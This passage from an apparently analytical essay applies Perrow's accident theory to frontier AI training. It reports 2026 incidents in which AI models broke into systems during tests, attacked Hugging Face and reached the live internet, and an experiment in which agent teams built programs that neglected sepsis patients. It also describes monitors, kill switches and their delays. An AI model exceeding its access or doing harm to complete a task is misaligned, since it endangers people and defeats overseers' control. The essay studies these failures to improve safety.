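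A model that has practised only on an offline copy of the web might also fail to recognise the real one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Extending these cases to models trained offline is conjecture, but the possibility is a reason to check a model again before giving it live access.

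Separating a model from its grader is harder because, in reinforcement learning, the grader's score has to change the model's weights. But the model doesn't need access to the grader's code, and separate tasks don't need to share a service that lets agents exchange messages. After the July attack, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced accounts' permanent permissions, and isolated untrusted code more strongly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

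OpenAI also recommends withholding a model's written reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of misconduct. If the graders could read it too, training might reward reasoning that merely looked good, making it less useful for monitoring.

Anthropic is removing or repairing training tasks that reward a model for working around limits on its tools. This is closer to redesign than adding a barrier, because it removes a cause of the behaviour. It works only for tasks someone has identified as faulty, which is why OpenAI recommends that both agents and people check the training data.

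Changing fewer things at once would make faults easier to trace. Suppose a developer makes ten changes between one model and the next, and the new model behaves badly. Ignoring combinations of three or more, there are 55 possible causes: the ten individual changes and the 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If the developer had made the changes one at a time and tested after each, a fault that appeared after the tenth would have to involve that change. That would leave ten possible causes, because the tenth change could have caused the fault alone or in combination with any one of the nine earlier changes.

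Ten full-size runs would cost about $1.3 billion at the earlier estimate of $130 million each, so most of this work would have to use small models. OpenAI took a related approach in August, holding back its largest reinforcement learning run until smaller ones had provided more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. But a small run can miss a fault that appears only in a stronger model or a longer task.

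### Adding time

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough. Engineers can already save a checkpoint and wait, so these rules mainly make people use slack they already have. Amodei has suggested going further. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, a developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing or deploying a model that reached a set level of capability.

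Time for review is useful only if reviewers can find what is wrong. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each level of capability brings new kinds of complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set levels above which work must stop. Otherwise, reviewers could approve a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

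One episode shows how delay can help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and available to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Perrow would probably have called this self-correction. But another part of the pipeline was failing while OpenAI learned from this one. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day after its security monitoring raised the alarm about the attack on Hugging Face.

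The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities, and may lengthen the wait later. This adds time between models. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October, or about one every six weeks, so 14 days is roughly a third of the time between them.

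A two-week delay is long enough to find some faults, but others take much longer to discover. OpenAI's monitors have caught unauthorised internet access within minutes. But one of the four break-ins in Anthropic's September assessment happened in January 2026, and the company did not discover it until August. The delay could still prevent a faulty model from immediately influencing its successor, and it gives researchers a fixed period to look for faults.

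Developers also need a way to stop a training run quickly. In September a model in training reached the live internet, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports.

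OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. OpenAI put the check in this software because it has a few standard routes for requests, while researchers constantly change the code for their own jobs. If Control Room fails, all the jobs it covers lose access to their models, but this does little harm because a training run can resume from its last checkpoint.

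The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A suspicious job might therefore run for about an hour. OpenAI replayed the July attack through its new monitoring and found that the first alert would have come more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough. But the September run continued for much longer than an hour, even though the August rules already existed.

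### Dividing the model into parts

A general model that does many jobs is a common-mode connection, because a fault in its weights can affect every job. A developer could instead train several smaller models for separate jobs and connect them only where necessary. If the coding model learned to cheat, the cheating would not spread to the others through shared weights. But much of a frontier model's value comes from combining skills, which narrow models cannot easily do.

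Dividing a system also creates connections between its parts. Nine parts that can all communicate with each other have 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 possible links. If eight of them communicate only through the ninth, there are eight links, but the ninth can then disrupt the whole system. The system may also fail even when each part works properly. A modular system is simpler only if the connections between modules are few and well understood, and if somebody checks what the modules do together.

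### When safeguards cause accidents

Perrow distrusted safety devices because each one can fail in its own way and gives the existing parts something new to interact with. The zirconium sheet that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor had been installed for safety. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes another case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, because a test tape simulating such an attack was running when a satellite came into view.

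Several of the AI accidents of 2026 also began in tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and the four Claude break-ins occurred in security evaluations built by one outside partner. The developers had left out the usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. These tests, which were meant to reveal danger, ran more dangerous versions of the models in environments that weren't properly closed.

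Searching for such accidents is also complicated. Anthropic first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet use and Claude to review those. The larger search found no further incidents of similar severity. Using Claude to inspect Claude is probably unavoidable at this scale, but any blind spot shared by the reviewer and the model under review would be a common-mode failure.

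OpenAI's monitoring has several layers. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models examine its reasoning and use of tools, and agents investigate whole transcripts before deciding whether to call a person. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation being monitored. The replay of the July attack suggests the layers can help. But each layer may rely on the others, and a person who receives an alert still has to know whose job it is to act.

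### An experiment with reviewing agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers make a team of AI agents safer. They compared a single agent with a team in which one agent managed eight others. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, 28 of which were sepsis cases.

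The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The goals conflicted because the budget covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 patients, half the number with sepsis. Meeting the 95 percent target meant catching 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. The researchers ran each combination of model and team about 30 times.

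Teams built programs that were less safe than those built by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then added reviewers, who had to approve each piece of work before its author could finish. In different versions, each programmer had its own reviewer, the programmers reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. They also ran all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. A shared group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models.

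Two changes worked reliably in combination. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one of the eight programmers became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of a single agent with every model.

The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it if they noticed. A single agent scored 24 points higher than the basic team on average across the models. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The safety document hardly affected testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious in their individual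 decisions.

The results were less clear in a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The combined change brought teams close to the single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. On ten consulting assignments, some unethical, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's team above the single agent on ethical conduct scores.

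These experiments support part of Perrow's warning. More review did not reliably produce more safety, and a strong model could do worse in a team than a weak one. But the reviewers mostly failed to help rather than causing accidents of their own. Their role was also to approve pieces of work, whereas OpenAI's monitors watch for forbidden actions and can have a job stopped. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on small tasks designed to force a conflict. The findings are more useful for deciding how developers should assign responsibility than for deciding whether they should have monitors.

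### Is good organisation enough?

Perrow thought that tight coupling requires central control, that complexity requires local judgement, and that these two requirements contradict each other. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that seemed to provide both, which they called high reliability organisations.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even a junior sailor on the flight deck must halt operations without asking permission if they see a danger. When the deck is busy, people defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank. Constant training gives the crew a shared understanding, so commanders can trust decisions their subordinates make.

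Sagan tested this theory and Perrow's against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the high reliability theory, but he found so many near misses that he mostly agreed with Perrow. The military treated safety as a priority and paid for plenty of backups, yet it still depended partly on luck.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson, the engineers who thought Perrow too pessimistic, reject both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. High reliability researchers often cite air traffic control, but the engineers attribute its safety largely to a design that deliberately loosened the coupling, which made the system easier for a good organisation to run. They also distinguish reliability from safety. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook vibration from the landing legs for contact with the ground and shut down the engines.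 The legs and the software both worked as designed, but the combination was unsafe.

The engineering critics propose treating safety as a matter of control instead. Engineers decide what the system must never do, design it to make those things difficult, and give someone responsibility for enforcing each limit. OpenAI's rule that frontier models in training must have no unauthorised access to the live internet fits this approach well. Nobody can write an equally precise rule for what a model must not learn, or check whether the trained model complies with it. The approach is therefore more useful for the computers around a model than for the model itself.

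The contradiction that worried Perrow is also milder in training than in a reactor. A junior employee can safely stop a run without understanding the whole system, because a mistaken halt does little harm. On a $130 million run lasting 100 days, an idle hour would waste about $54,000 of chip rental. The operators at Three Mile Island had no comparably safe option. AI developers face a similar problem mainly after a halt, when someone must judge whether a strange result is harmless and the run can resume.

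The sepsis experiment compared central and local control. Under central control, programmers had to report any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do. Under local control, every programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system. Neither arrangement closed the gap. The safety lead worked better because one agent could see the whole system and had the authority to repair its parts. This resembles the carrier crew more than Perrow's theory would suggest, although a team of nine programs is much easier to reorganise than a company.

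Amodei believes the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build and govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but sees no explanation of why they should do the same for much stronger ones.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's break-ins partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better organisation can correct the security failure, and Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its latest delay. The two faults in the models come from what they learned in training.

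### Resilience when prevention fails

Society can also prepare for accidents that developers fail to prevent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that how fast its effects arrive will depend largely on human and organisational change.

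Resilience would lower net catastrophic potential without making training simpler. A hospital that can work from paper records and disconnect its equipment from the network would lose fewer patients if an escaped model attacked it. The same preparations would help against criminals and ordinary software failures, so the money would not be wasted if no AI accident happened. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow similarly argued for smaller concentrations of dangerous materials, people and economic power, so that any one disaster would do less damage.

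The answer depends largely on what kind of catastrophe one expects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast is compatible with this, because it concerned well-specified tasks. Institutions may have time to adapt if the gap persists, but if it closes and people permanently lose control of a model, resilience may not make recovery possible.

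### What would have to be true

Someone who wants to tolerate and improve frontier training could place it low on the horizontal axis, believing that an accident would do no more harm than one at a chemical plant. Containment and resilience make this easier to believe, but the faults that remain in the weights must also have limited effects or become apparent early. Small accidents have to give warning of large ones, and developers have to learn from them in time. The events of 2026 are mixed evidence, since OpenAI changed a great deal after July but one of its models still reached the internet in September.

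Perrow tolerated some technologies partly because they would be expensive to replace, so placing frontier training higher on his vertical axis, the cost of alternatives, would make more danger acceptable. Someone who defends frontier training this way would have to believe that society would lose a great deal without stronger models, even with present models and narrow ones still available. The harm from a short delay would not be enough to show this, because people would get most of the benefits later.

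The effort required must also be modest. OpenAI has accepted significant costs and delays to frontier research, and a fifth more computation for the activity it monitors, which a rich company can afford. The larger difficulty is that the company could relax most of these measures on its own. Air traffic control improved under rules that pilots and airlines had to follow, so Perrow's third category never meant letting an industry supervise itself. Anyone who relies on voluntary measures must believe that developers will keep them when a competitor is ahead, and will not respond to each safety improvement by training something more dangerous, as shipowners responded to theirs by running their ships harder.
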